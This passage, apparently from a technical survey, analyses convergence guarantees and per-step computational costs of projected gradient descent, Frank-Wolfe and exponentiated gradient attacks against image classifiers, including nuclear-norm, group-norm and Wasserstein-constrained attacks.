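f(δ′) ≤ f(δ) + ⟨g, δ′ − δ⟩ + (L/2)‖δ′ − δ‖₂²

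so the last term limits how far the loss can rise above its linear estimate.

### Measures of progress

Without constraints, the length of the gradient is the usual measure of how close a point is to being stationary. This measure fails with constraints because, as *Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Symmetric-NMF under Simplicial Constraint* (2017) points out, a stationary point can be on the boundary of the feasible set, where the gradient need not be zero. In the two-feature example, the gradient of the margin has length 5 everywhere, even at the best feasible point.

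For projected gradient descent, the standard substitute is the gradient mapping:

G = (δ − P(δ − ηg)) / η

G equals the gradient when the projection P changes nothing, which is why *Non-convex Conditional Gradient Sliding* (2017) prefers this measure. However, the length of G depends on the step size η. In the two-feature example with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the length at δ = 0 is 5 for η = 0.01, 4.24 for η = 0.1 and 0.42 for η = 1. The Frank-Wolfe gap at the same point is 2.1 and does not depend on a step size. The gap is measured in units of loss, and the length of G in loss per unit of distance.

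For exponentiated gradient, one can replace the projected step with the multiplicative one and measure how far the point moves in the ℓ1 norm. Some papers instead use the Bregman residual, the divergence between the next point and the current one, but a small residual can be misleading.

### The guarantees for smooth losses

The proof for projected gradient descent is short. Let p be the point after the projection. Because p is the nearest feasible point to δ − ηg,

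⟨g, δ − p⟩ ≥ ‖δ − p‖₂² / η

By the smoothness inequality, each step with η = 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖G‖₂²/(2L). The total decrease can't exceed Δ, so after T steps the smallest ‖G‖₂² is at most 2LΔ/T.

Shao and colleagues prove a more general result for mirror descent. It holds in any norm, if the function that generates the Bregman divergence is strongly convex in that norm, meaning it curves upwards at a guaranteed minimum rate. With exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2L), the smallest squared length of the mapping is at most 8LΔ/T. Exponentiated gradient is the case where the norm is ℓ1.

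*Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (Lacoste-Julien, 2016) gives a simple proof that, for Frank-Wolfe, the gap falls in proportion to 1/√T. The version in *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) has explicit constants and chooses each step size by line search or by a formula that uses L. According to *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023), a constant step size of 1/√(T + 1), which doesn't depend on L, also achieves this rate, and no better rate is possible in general.

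| Method | Measure | Bound on its smallest value in T iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, raw gradient steps | Euclidean length of the gradient mapping | √(2LΔ/T) |
| Frank-Wolfe, line search or short steps | Frank-Wolfe gap | √(2LD²Δ/T), if T ≥ 2Δ/(LD²) |
| Exponentiated gradient | ℓ1 length of the corresponding mapping | √(8L₁Δ/T), with L₁ the smoothness constant in the ℓ1 norm |

### Why equal rates don't mean equal guarantees

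All three bounds shrink as 1/√T, but Lacoste-Julien notes that the rates for Frank-Wolfe and projected gradient descent concern "slightly different measures of stationarity". The difference matters when we convert one measure into the other. At any point,

η‖G‖₂² ≤ Frank-Wolfe gap

because p is feasible, so the gap is at least ⟨g, δ − p⟩. Buzaglo and Kornowski (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, prove a slightly more general form. Roy, Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2022), in *Constrained Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with State-dependent Markov Data*, print the inequality without the factor η, which can't be right in general. In the two-feature example with η = 0.1, it would require 18 to be at most 2.1.

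In the other direction, with η = 1/L, the gap at the next point p is at most 2D‖G‖₂. Half of this bound comes from the projection and half from the change in the gradient between δ and p.

The guarantee for projected gradient descent also bounds the Frank-Wolfe gap, by 2√(2LD²Δ/T), which is only twice the Frank-Wolfe bound. But a bound on the gap limits the gradient mapping G only to ‖G‖₂ ≤ √(L × gap), which gives a rate of T to the power −1/4. If L = 1, Δ = 10 and D² = 2,682, the theorem for projected gradient descent guarantees a gradient mapping of length 0.01 or less within 200,000 iterations. Deriving the same guarantee from the Frank-Wolfe bound on the gap requires about five trillion. These are worst-case limits, so they don't show that projected gradient descent is actually faster.

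### The proof for the Frank-Wolfe attack

Chen and colleagues extended the Frank-Wolfe guarantee to their attack, which uses momentum and a constant step size γ. Their Theorem 4.4 bounds the smallest gap in T iterations by

√(2CLD²Δ/T), where C = (3 − β)/(1 − β)

and β is the weight on the old momentum average. The proof goes as follows:

1. An iteration moves δ by γ(v − δ), a distance of at most γD. By smoothness, the loss changes by at most γ⟨g, v − δ⟩ + γ²LD²/2.
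2. If the oracle chose v using the current gradient, ⟨g, v − δ⟩ would be minus the gap. It uses the momentum average m instead, which adds at most γD‖g − m‖₂.
3. The gradient changes by at most γLD per iteration, and averaging multiplies the accumulated error by β each time. The error ‖g − m‖₂ therefore stays below γLD/(1 − β).
4. Adding up all T iterations, and using the fact that the loss can't fall by more than Δ, shows that the average gap is at most Δ/(γT) + γCLD²/2. Choosing γ to minimise this sum gives the theorem, since the smallest gap can't exceed the average.

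C is 3 when β = 0 and 21 when β = 0.9, the value used in the experiments. The theorem therefore requires seven times as many iterations with momentum as without it.

Part of C comes from rounding up. The errors in step 3 add up to at most γLD(β + β² + …), which is γLDβ/(1 − β). Chen and colleagues replace the β in the numerator by 1. Keeping it gives C = (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 1 when β = 0, matching the theorem for ordinary Frank-Wolfe, and 19 when β = 0.9. But even in this sharper version, momentum only adds error to the gradient, so the bound can't explain why momentum made the attacks faster.

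The theorem also concerns the iterate with the smallest gap, whereas the algorithm as written returns the last one.

### Sign steps have the same guarantee

The usual ℓ∞ attack takes sign steps, which the theorem for raw gradient steps doesn't cover. A proof of only a few lines bounds the Frank-Wolfe gap for sign steps.

Let rᵢ be how far coordinate i can move in the direction that lowers the loss before it reaches the end of its interval. The gap is then Σ|gᵢ|rᵢ. A sign step followed by clipping moves the coordinate by min(η, rᵢ). Since rᵢ is at most 2ε, this is at least rᵢη/(2ε), as long as η is no larger than 2ε. Each step therefore achieves at least a fraction η/(2ε) of the gap, to first order, and smoothness adds at most Lη²d/2 to the loss. Adding up the steps as before gives

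smallest gap ≤ 2εΔ/(ηT) + εLηd

With the best η, the right-hand side is √(8ε²dLΔ/T). The squared diameter of an ℓ∞ ball is 4ε²d, so the right-hand side equals √(2LD²Δ/T), the bound for Frank-Wolfe without momentum. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer Frank-Wolfe to the standard attack under ℓ∞.

The bound allows individual steps to raise the loss. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) measured how often this happens in a different ℓ∞ attack on models that keep adapting during use. Between 3.2% and 3.4% of the attack's projected updates failed to lower the loss, and rejecting those updates reduced the success rate by at most 0.38 percentage points.

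### The bound in numbers

Take Chen and colleagues' ImageNet attacks, with 268,203 values per image and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Each value can differ by at most 0.1 between two feasible perturbations, so D² is about 2,682. Suppose that L = 1 and the initial excess loss Δ is 10. To guarantee a gap of 1, a tenth of that excess, the theorems need:

| Method and theorem | Iterations |
|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe, Chen and colleagues, β = 0 | 161,000 |
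| Frank-Wolfe, Chen and colleagues, β = 0.9 | 1,126,000 |
| Frank-Wolfe without momentum, sharper constant | 54,000 |
| Projected sign steps | 54,000 |
| Projected raw gradient steps | 215,000 |

The attacks succeeded after about five iterations. For T = 5 and β = 0, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 179, which is useless when the loss can't fall by more than 10.

The theorem and the experiments differ just as much in step size. For 161,000 iterations, the theorem sets γ to about 0.00012, while the experiments used 0.1. With the theorem's γ, five iterations would change each pixel value by at most 0.00003.

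The values of L and Δ are illustrative, but no plausible choice makes the bound useful for a five-step attack. For the bound to guarantee a gap of 1 at T = 5, LΔ would have to be about 0.0003. The product LD² is pessimistic because it combines the sharpest curvature in any direction with the longest distance across the feasible set. Lacoste-Julien's version replaces it with a single curvature constant, which can be much smaller. Also, an attack can stop once the prediction flips, which may happen long before the gap is small.

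### Faster rates for convex losses

If f is convex, the Frank-Wolfe gap is at least as large as the excess loss, as the survey *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) explains. A gap of 0.01 then proves that the loss is within 0.01 of the minimum. The rates are also better. Frank-Wolfe's excess loss falls in proportion to LD²/T, and projected gradient descent with η = 1/L guarantees at most

L‖δ₀ − δ*‖₂² / (2T)

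where δ₀ is the start and δ* a solution. In the ImageNet example, the squared distance from the original image to any feasible point is at most 670, so 336 iterations would guarantee an excess loss of 1.

The away-step and pairwise variants of Frank-Wolfe do better still on sets with flat faces, such as the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, their error shrinks geometrically with the number of iterations. There is no such guarantee for non-convex losses, where *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) proves only the usual 1/√T rate.

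Few attacks meet the convexity condition. A targeted attack on a linear classifier meets it if the attack minimises the cross-entropy for the target class. An untargeted attack that minimises the negative cross-entropy does not meet it, even on a linear classifier with two classes, because the loss is then concave. With a deep network, both losses are generally non-convex.

### Where entropy replaces the dimension by its logarithm

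Exponentiated gradient has a version of the convex guarantee in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the start to the solution replaces half the squared distance. If the d weights all start at 1/d, that divergence is ln d minus the entropy of the solution, so it never exceeds ln d. The excess loss after T iterations is at most

L₁ ln d / T

The constant L₁ is the smoothness constant in the ℓ1 norm, the most that any one entry of the gradient can change per unit of ℓ1 distance. The corresponding bound for projected gradient descent from the same start is L/(2T), with the Euclidean constant L. L₁ is never larger than L and can be up to d times smaller, so the choice of method depends on the loss:

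- If the loss is half the square of a sum of all coordinates with mixed signs, L₁ = 1 and L = d. For an image with 268,203 values, the bounds are 12.5/T for exponentiated gradient and about 134,000/T for projected gradient descent.
- If the loss is half the sum of the squared coordinates, both constants are 1 and projected gradient descent has the better bound, by a factor of 25.

One cannot take the logarithm from one theorem and the smoothness constant from the other.

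A similar trade-off applies when the loss is convex but not smooth. Shao and colleagues quote a regret bound for signed exponentiated gradient that grows with M∞√(T ln d), where M∞ is the largest gradient entry. Regret is the total excess loss over T steps compared with the best fixed point. The Euclidean bound instead uses the gradient's length, which can be √d times its largest entry. For the same image, √d is 518 and √(ln d) is 3.5. If only a few gradient entries are large, the length is close to the largest entry and exponentiated gradient has little advantage.

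These advantages apply to the simplex and the ℓ1 ball. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 allows an ℓ1 norm of about 13,400 in this image, which is large enough to cancel them.

For non-convex losses with exact gradients, Shao and colleagues' bound contains no logarithm at all. (The logarithm in their non-convex results comes from having to estimate gradients.) The dimension can still enter through the smoothness constant and the strong convexity of φ, their entropy-like function for signed numbers. Its curvature in a direction v is

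Σ vᵢ²/(|δᵢ| + β) ≥ ‖v‖₁² / (‖δ‖₁ + dβ)

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, where β is now the small constant in φ. With β = 1/d and an ℓ1 limit of 12, the denominator is at most 13, however large the image. With β = 1, it could reach 3,084 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the theorem would require much shorter steps. This is a good reason for their choice of β.

### When small steps don't mean convergence

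A multiplicative update hardly moves a weight that is close to zero, even if increasing the weight would quickly reduce the objective. Chen, Li and So (2024), in *Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms*, show that the Bregman residual can therefore be close to zero at a point that is not stationary.

In the two-feature example, each exponentiated gradient step multiplies the ratio of the second weight to the first by e. Suppose the second weight starts at e⁻²⁰, about 0.000000002. After one step, nearly all the weight is still on the wrong feature, and the Frank-Wolfe gap is about 1 for a total weight of 1. The Bregman residual is only about 0.000000002, which makes the search appear to have converged. The two weights become equal only after about 20 steps.

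This is consistent with the convex guarantee, because the divergence from the start to the solution is now 20. Starting with equal weights fixes this in a convex problem, but a non-convex loss can drive a weight towards zero during the search. Chen, Li and So construct a two-variable problem in which lowering one variable reduces the loss at first, but raising it reduces the loss later. By then, the multiplicative method has made that variable so small that it stays near zero for an arbitrarily long time. Projected gradient descent quickly reaches the global minimum on the same problem.

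These traps arise only with a divergence whose gradient is infinite at the edge of its domain, as it is for the ordinary entropy. Shao and colleagues' φ has a finite gradient at zero, so it doesn't create them, although a small β still makes entries near zero slow to grow. The Frank-Wolfe gap would reveal the problem in either case.

### Sensitivity to the starting point

Two runs of exponentiated gradient can also drift apart from almost identical starting points. In June 2026, Vansover-Hager, Schliserman and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror Descent Beyond Euclidean Stability*, proved that a change of size s in the starting weights can grow to at least

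(1/5) min(1, s·exp(ηT))

in the ℓ1 norm after T steps, even for a linear loss with no gradient entry larger than 1. If there are at least 1/s weights, this holds for every starting point. With 3,072 weights, s = 0.001 and ηT = 7, two runs can end at least 0.2 apart, which is 200 times their initial distance.

The proof adds a little weight to the smallest entry and chooses a loss that favours it. The added weight is small in absolute terms but large relative to that entry, and multiplication preserves the ratio. With a linear loss, projected gradient descent can't drive the two runs apart, because each step shifts both by the same amount and projection never increases the distance between two points.

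Vansover-Hager and colleagues also prove an upper bound that is exponential in ηT and holds for non-convex losses with bounded, smoothly changing gradients. This sensitivity doesn't prevent convergence, and an attack may find equally good perturbations from both starts. It matters more for a search that stops at the first success, since nearly identical starts could give noticeably different perturbations. For convex, smooth losses, the researchers show that adding a pull towards a fixed reference point restores stability but slows convergence slightly.

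### Losses with corners

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump between two points that are arbitrarily close, and no finite L satisfies the smoothness assumption.

Chen and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for general networks. They defend it with evidence that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, makes the loss smoother. That evidence concerns changes to the weights, and they extend it to inputs by analogy with the first layer. The extension is unconvincing because batch normalisation in a trained model normally applies a fixed scale and shift, so a ReLU network that uses it is still piecewise linear.

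*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) instead gives a guarantee for a specific kind of network. If the network is wide enough and the ℓ2 limit small enough, projected gradient descent with raw steps very probably comes close to a local minimum within a number of iterations proportional to 1/η². The required width grows as d^(5/2), which is about 17 million for a 784-pixel MNIST image, before any constant factor.

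A more general approach changes the definition of stationarity. The function |z| has a slope of size 1 everywhere except at its minimum, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the iterates approach that minimum. Under Goldstein's definition, a point is stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within a radius ρ of it is zero. For |z|, the slopes −1 and 1 average to zero, so any point within ρ of the minimum counts as stationary.

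In October 2026, Buzaglo and Kornowski gave optimal algorithms for this definition with constraints. Each algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it takes small steps near the starting point and evaluates the gradient at a random point on the line between the starting point and the current position. On average, this gradient times the displacement equals the exact change in loss between those two points, even if the loss has corners, so the proof doesn't need L.

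Let M bound the typical length of the gradient, and let τ be the target accuracy. The number of gradients needed is proportional to:

- ΔM²/(ρτ³) with projections, up to a logarithmic factor, where τ bounds the gradient mapping for the averaged gradient at every step size
- ΔD³M²/(ρτ³) with a linear minimisation oracle, where τ bounds the Frank-Wolfe gap for the averaged gradient

The factor D³ reflects the units, not a penalty for avoiding projections. The gap is at most D times the gradient mapping's largest length over all step sizes, so a mapping of length at most τ/D guarantees a gap of at most τ. Substituting τ/D into the projection bound produces the same D³. The methods differ in the number of oracle calls, which grows as 1/τ⁵ for the projection-free method because it calls the oracle many times per gradient.

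Buzaglo and Kornowski prove matching lower bounds for noisy gradients. They also cite a 2026 result by Kornowski that exact gradients, which white-box attacks have, don't improve the projection rate.

The guarantees remain far from practice. In the ImageNet example with M = 1 and ρ = 1, reaching a gap of 1 with the oracle theorem's settings takes about 100 million gradients. The guarantees also don't carry over to ordinary projected gradient descent or Frank-Wolfe on a ReLU network, because the algorithms they cover differ from these usual attacks.

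Another paper from that month, *Composite Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion with Optimal Oracle Complexity* (2026), covers a nonsmooth loss plus a convex penalty, with projection as a special case. It confirms that the new kind of stationarity reduces to the old one if the loss is smooth and ρ is small enough.

The definition of Goldstein stationarity under constraints isn't settled yet. The ball of radius ρ can extend beyond the feasible set, so an average may include gradients at invalid images. *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (November 2026) instead takes every gradient at a feasible point.

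### A stationary point may not be a useful perturbation

Reaching a stationary point does not guarantee that the prediction flips. In the two-feature example with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, the best feasible perturbation is stationary, but the margin there is still 0.6. In a deep network, a search can also stop at a poor local minimum or on a plateau. In the extreme case of the defended network whose gradient rounded to zero, every measure of progress is zero at the original image, so the attack meets the theorems' guarantee without moving.

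A stationary point can also be a saddle point or even a local maximum rather than a local minimum, and checking which it is can be computationally intractable for non-convex problems.

When an attack succeeds, converging to a stationary point moves it away from the smallest perturbation. In the two-feature example with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.45, the Frank-Wolfe gap at the minimal perturbation is 1.15, so an attack that runs until the gap is small will go well past that perturbation. The theorems can apply to each run of a bisection over the limit, but they don't rule out the false failures that make the bisection return too large a limit. They don't cover Decoupled Direction and Norm or Fast Minimum-Norm, because the proofs assume a fixed feasible set.

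## The cost of a step and how it grows

Convergence theorems bound the number of iterations, but an attack's running time also depends on how long each iteration takes. In all three methods, each iteration runs a forward and a backward pass through the model to compute the loss and its gradient. Each iteration also includes a step that keeps the perturbation inside the feasible set, and only the time this step takes differs between methods.

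### What the constraint costs

*Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (Combettes and Pokutta, 2021) compares the two operations on common feasible sets. The table gives their operation counts without constant factors, for an input with d values. The last row comes from *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020).

| Feasible set | Projection | Linear minimisation oracle |
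|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | d | d |
| ℓ2 ball | d | d |
| ℓ1 ball | d, or d log d with a full sort | d |
| Probability simplex | d, or d log d with a full sort | d |
| Nuclear-norm ball, a × b matrices with a ≤ b | a²b | N ln(a + b) √(σ/τ) |
| Wasserstein ball | d² log d per inner iteration | d² per inner iteration |

In the nuclear-norm row, N is the number of nonzero entries in the gradient, σ its largest singular value and τ the accuracy required. Exponentiated gradient on the simplex takes d exponentials, a sum and d divisions. The signed variant takes twice as many operations, so that number also grows in proportion to d.

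The oracle should never take much more computation than a projection. *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (2025) proves this for every closed, bounded convex set by showing that projecting a large multiple of the negative gradient gives a point close to the one the oracle would return. This is why projected gradient descent with a large enough step reached the same corner as Frank-Wolfe in the ℓ1 example.

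Under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the oracle saves negligible time over projection. Under ℓ1, Combettes and Pokutta found it about 100 times faster for large inputs, although both running times grow in proportion to d. But in *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem* (2026), projecting 100,000 values onto the simplex took between 0.06 and 0.1 milliseconds on one processor thread, so the oracle can save at most about 0.1 milliseconds at that size. Most of the advantage also disappears when the perturbed input must stay within the box, because both operations then need a sort.

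### Sorting an image and running a model

The Vision Transformer that Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked has 85.81 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A standard model of this size cuts the image into 196 patches and adds one extra token. Nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass needs about

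2 × 85.81 million × 197 ≈ 34 billion operations

A backward pass that computes only the gradient with respect to the input costs about the same again, for a total of 68 billion.

Sorting the 150,528 values takes about 150,528 × log₂(150,528), or 2.6 million, comparisons. The model does about 26,000 times as much arithmetic as the sort.

Operation counts understate the time a sort takes, because a graphics processor (GPU) spends much of a sort moving data. *A Memory Bandwidth-Efficient Hybrid Radix Sort on GPUs* (2016) cites rates of over a billion values per second. At that rate, the sort would take 0.15 milliseconds per image in a large batch. If the GPU sustains 10 trillion operations per second on the model, the two passes take 6.8 milliseconds, so the sort adds about 2%. A method that avoids the sort but needs one extra step in a run of 40 therefore takes longer overall.

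For a very small model, enforcing the constraint is a significant part of the computation. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,840 weights, so its forward and backward passes take about 31,000 operations, while sorting 784 pixels takes about 7,500 comparisons. An attack on such a model is still fast.

### The nuclear norm

Some sets are harder to project onto, such as those defined by a limit on the nuclear norm. One colour channel of a perturbation is a matrix. The singular value decomposition expresses this matrix as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The weights are the singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Limiting this norm favours perturbations made of few patterns, much as an ℓ1 limit favours changes to few pixels.

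To project onto the nuclear-norm ball, the attack computes a full singular value decomposition, projects the singular values onto the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, and rebuilds the matrix. The Frank-Wolfe oracle needs only the leading pair of singular vectors of the negative gradient, and it scales their outer product to the radius. The Lanczos algorithm finds this pair by repeatedly multiplying the negative gradient by vectors. For example, if the radius is 3 and a matrix has singular values 3 and 1, projection changes them to 2.5 and 0.5. If the negative gradient is that same matrix, the oracle returns a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.

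Optimisation papers often use this as their main example of an oracle that needs little computation. For images, it saves less than the formulas suggest. A full decomposition of a 224 × 224 channel takes roughly 20 × 224³ operations, so three channels take 0.7 billion, or 1% of the arithmetic in the transformer's two passes. The decompositions probably take a larger share of the running time, since they are harder to run in parallel than a network's matrix products. Combettes and Pokutta found that the oracle's advantage grows with the size of the matrix, so it is smallest for the 32 × 32 channels of CIFAR-10.

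The better reason to use the nuclear norm is that it gives a different kind of perturbation. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) uses this oracle in an attack whose perturbations look like blurring instead of noise. Each step adds at most one pattern (*Conditional Gradient Methods*), so an attack with few steps gives a simple perturbation. The step size is the Frank-Wolfe gap divided by L‖v − δ‖₂², capped at 1, where v is the oracle's output and L is an estimate of the loss's smoothness constant. The attack enforces the box constraint only at the end, by clipping the final image.

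The results below are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 81.25% before the attacks, and each attack took 20 steps.

| Attack | Accuracy | Mean ℓ2 norm | Mean nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe, nuclear limit 1 | 44.28% | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Frank-Wolfe, nuclear limit 3 | 3.06% | 3.37 | 2.72 |
| Projected gradient, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 49.95% | 1.68 | 3.88 |

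The perturbations in the second row are twice as long in the ℓ2 norm as projected gradient's, which could explain much of the result that Kazemi and colleagues credit to the perturbations' structure. The first row is better evidence for the role of structure, since that attack did more damage than projected gradient with a smaller ℓ2 norm. But the projected gradient attack was not designed to keep its ℓ2 norm small, so an attack with an ℓ2 limit of 1.38 would have been a fairer comparison.

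In the first two rows, the last two columns appear to show ℓ2 norms larger than the nuclear norms, which is impossible for a matrix. The nuclear norms are probably averages over the three colour channels, in which case a nuclear limit of 1 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to √3. An experiment on networks with proven ℓ2 robustness also suggests this. One network had a certified accuracy of 52.26% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25, but the attack with a nuclear limit of 0.25 reduced its accuracy to 48.66%. If the certificate is valid, this could only happen if some perturbations had an ℓ2 norm above 0.25.

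A different defence hides random pixels and reconstructs them. On two of three CIFAR-10 models with this defence, projected gradient descent beat even the attack with a nuclear-norm limit of 3.

### Group norms

To confine the blurring to part of an image, Kazemi and colleagues divide the pixels into groups and add up the groups' nuclear norms. The oracle then changes only one group per step. With optional weights, changes to smooth regions, where people notice them most, count more toward the limit.

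Their formula chooses the group whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but the exact oracle would choose the one with the largest singular value. Suppose one group's gradient has singular values 3 and 3, and another's has 5 and 0. The formula picks the first group because its nuclear norm is 6 and the second's is 5. To first order, however, a single pattern of size 1 lowers the loss by only 3 in the first group, compared with 5 in the second. The attack still works with the wrong group, but its steps are weaker than necessary and the Frank-Wolfe gap it computes can be too small.

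Simpler group norms take the Euclidean length or the largest entry of each group, and both operations remain fast. For the sum of the groups' largest entries, *Near-Linear Time Projection onto the ℓ1,∞ Ball* (2023) gives a projection that takes time nearly proportional to the number of entries when the result is very sparse.

The number of reruns matters more. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) introduced group-sparse attacks that minimise a penalised objective using ADMM, which splits the objective into simpler parts and solves them in turn. It sets the penalty weights by binary search, rerunning the whole attack for each trial. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) avoids these reruns and reports being much faster. Its targeted attacks always succeeded, changing an average of 5.5 of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 of 423 on ImageNet.

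### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount of brightness moved times how far it moves. A slightly shifted picture is close to the original in this distance, although many of its pixel values can be very different.

Wu and colleagues search over transport plans. A plan is a matrix Π whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, at a cost of Cᵢⱼ per unit. No entry can be negative. Row i must sum to pixel i's original value xᵢ, and the column sums give the new image. The total cost can't exceed ε times the total brightness.

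Each row therefore lies on a simplex, scaled to xᵢ, and only the limit on the total cost connects the rows. A multiplier λ turns that limit into a price on transport. This is the dual problem: find the price at which the best plan just meets the limit. For a given price, each row has its own solution:

- Projected gradient descent subtracts λC from the matrix that its gradient step produced, then projects each row onto its simplex.
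- The Frank-Wolfe oracle sends all of pixel i's brightness to the pixel j with the smallest gⱼ + λCᵢⱼ, where g is the gradient with respect to the image.

Bisection finds the right penalty weight in about 15 iterations, raising it when the resulting plan exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

For the oracle, unlike for projection, the penalty on transport cost may not be enough to determine the plan. Suppose a pixel has brightness 1, and moving all of it to a neighbour has a transport cost of 1 and lowers the loss by 1. If the limit on transport cost is 0.3, the best plan moves 0.3 of the brightness. But the oracle moves everything and breaks the limit if the penalty per unit of transport cost is below 1, and it moves nothing if the penalty is above 1. At exactly 1, every split is equally good.

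Wu and colleagues solve this by adding an entropy term, γ Σ Πᵢⱼ ln Πᵢⱼ, to the oracle's objective. The solution for each row is then

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ exp(−(gⱼ + λCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ makes the row sum to xᵢ. This is one step of exponentiated gradient from equal weights, with a step size of 1/γ. In the example with γ = 0.001, a price of about 1.00085 moves exactly 0.3.

The earlier attack, from *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019), adds an entropy term to the projection instead. To test its accuracy, Wu and colleagues projected a random point at distance 0.797 onto a ball of radius 0.5. The result should have been at distance 0.5, but it was between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on γ. A smaller γ brought the distance closer to 0.5 but required more iterations and eventually caused numerical failure. Each inexact projection pulls the perturbed image towards the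 original, so small steps make almost no progress.

The effect on the attacks was large. These are accuracies after each attack, using the strongest Sinkhorn setting that ran without numerical failure:

| Data and limit ε | Projected Sinkhorn | Projected gradient, dual projection | Frank-Wolfe, dual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
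| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The ImageNet row covers only 100 images. The setup otherwise favors the Sinkhorn attack, because Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct its images and let them break the box constraint. They corrected the final images from their own attacks with a special projection onto both the box and Wasserstein constraints, since clipping an image to the box removes brightness and leaves the Wasserstein distance undefined. This projection weakened their attacks, sometimes considerably. On MNIST at 0.1, the accuracy under projected gradient descent would have been 42.6% without it.

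Replacing the inexact projection made far more difference than choosing between projected gradient descent and Frank-Wolfe, which never differ by more than about four points in the table. It also made each projection about 26 to 37 times as fast on CIFAR-10, because the dual projection needed 15 inner iterations where projected Sinkhorn needed 79, and each iteration ran five to seven times as fast. An iteration of the Frank-Wolfe oracle was two to three times faster than one of the dual projection, because it doesn't sort.

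These ratios depend on the hardware. The timings come from a P100 GPU, and on a 2080 Ti a projected Sinkhorn iteration was slightly faster than a dual projection iteration on ImageNet. Operation counts also predict the ratios poorly. A Sinkhorn iteration takes on the order of d² operations and a dual projection iteration d² log d, but the Sinkhorn iteration evaluates the Lambert function many times, which took 26% to 32% of its running time. The operation count for the elastic-net version of exponentiated gradient doesn't reflect these evaluations either, though it needs only one per pixel value.

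A full transport plan for a 224 × 224 colour image has 22.7 billion entries and fills 91 gigabytes in single precision. Fifteen rounds of sorting its rows would take about 5.8 trillion comparisons, 86 times the arithmetic in the transformer's two passes. All three attacks therefore move brightness only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood and within one colour channel. This shrinks the plan to 3.8 million entries and the sorting to about 260 million comparisons. The restriction cuts the work by a factor of about 22,000, whereas replacing projection with the oracle cuts it by a factor of two or three.

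Steps that take less compute help most in adversarial training. Wu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with their Frank-Wolfe attack, and the model kept 56.8% accuracy against all three attacks at ε = 0.005, compared with 41.2% for one trained with projected Sinkhorn.

### Batches

A GPU is efficient when it does the same operation on many images at once, such as clipping, rescaling or taking signs. A projection that sorts needs several small operations in sequence, and each takes a fixed time to start. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) found that for vectors of a few hundred to a few thousand values, starting these operations and moving data to and from memory take longer than the arithmetic. A CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, is in this range. To reduce this overhead, the paper combines the whole simplex projection into one GPU program that handles many vectors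 in parallel.

Projecting a single vector can be slower on a GPU than on a CPU. In *Parallel Newton methods*, projecting 100,000 values took roughly 1 millisecond on an A100 GPU, over ten times as long as on one CPU thread. This would slow an attack that projects its images one by one, but projecting a whole batch together spreads that time across the images.

Methods that make a separate decision for each image are harder to batch. In away-step Frank-Wolfe, one image may need an away step while the next needs an ordinary one, and each has its own list of corners. Korotkova and Katrutsa call the method "not batch-friendly" and timed it on single images. Backtracking line search also slows a batch, because the step isn't finished until the image that needs the most trials is done. Wu and colleagues avoid batching difficulties with sparse transport plans by storing each pixel's 25 possible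 destinations as a row of an ordinary matrix, so the GPU can process all rows together.

### Memory

Projected gradient descent, plain Frank-Wolfe and exponentiated gradient each store a few arrays the size of the image. Away-step and pairwise Frank-Wolfe also store the corners that make up the current perturbation. *Linear-memory and Decomposition-invariant Linearly Convergent Conditional Gradient Algorithm for Structured Polytopes* (Garber and Meshi, 2016) reports that both the memory and the extra work per iteration can grow with the square of the dimension. *The Pivoting Framework* (2024) also finds that this overhead is greatest in high dimensions when the corners have few zeros, as they do under ℓ∞.

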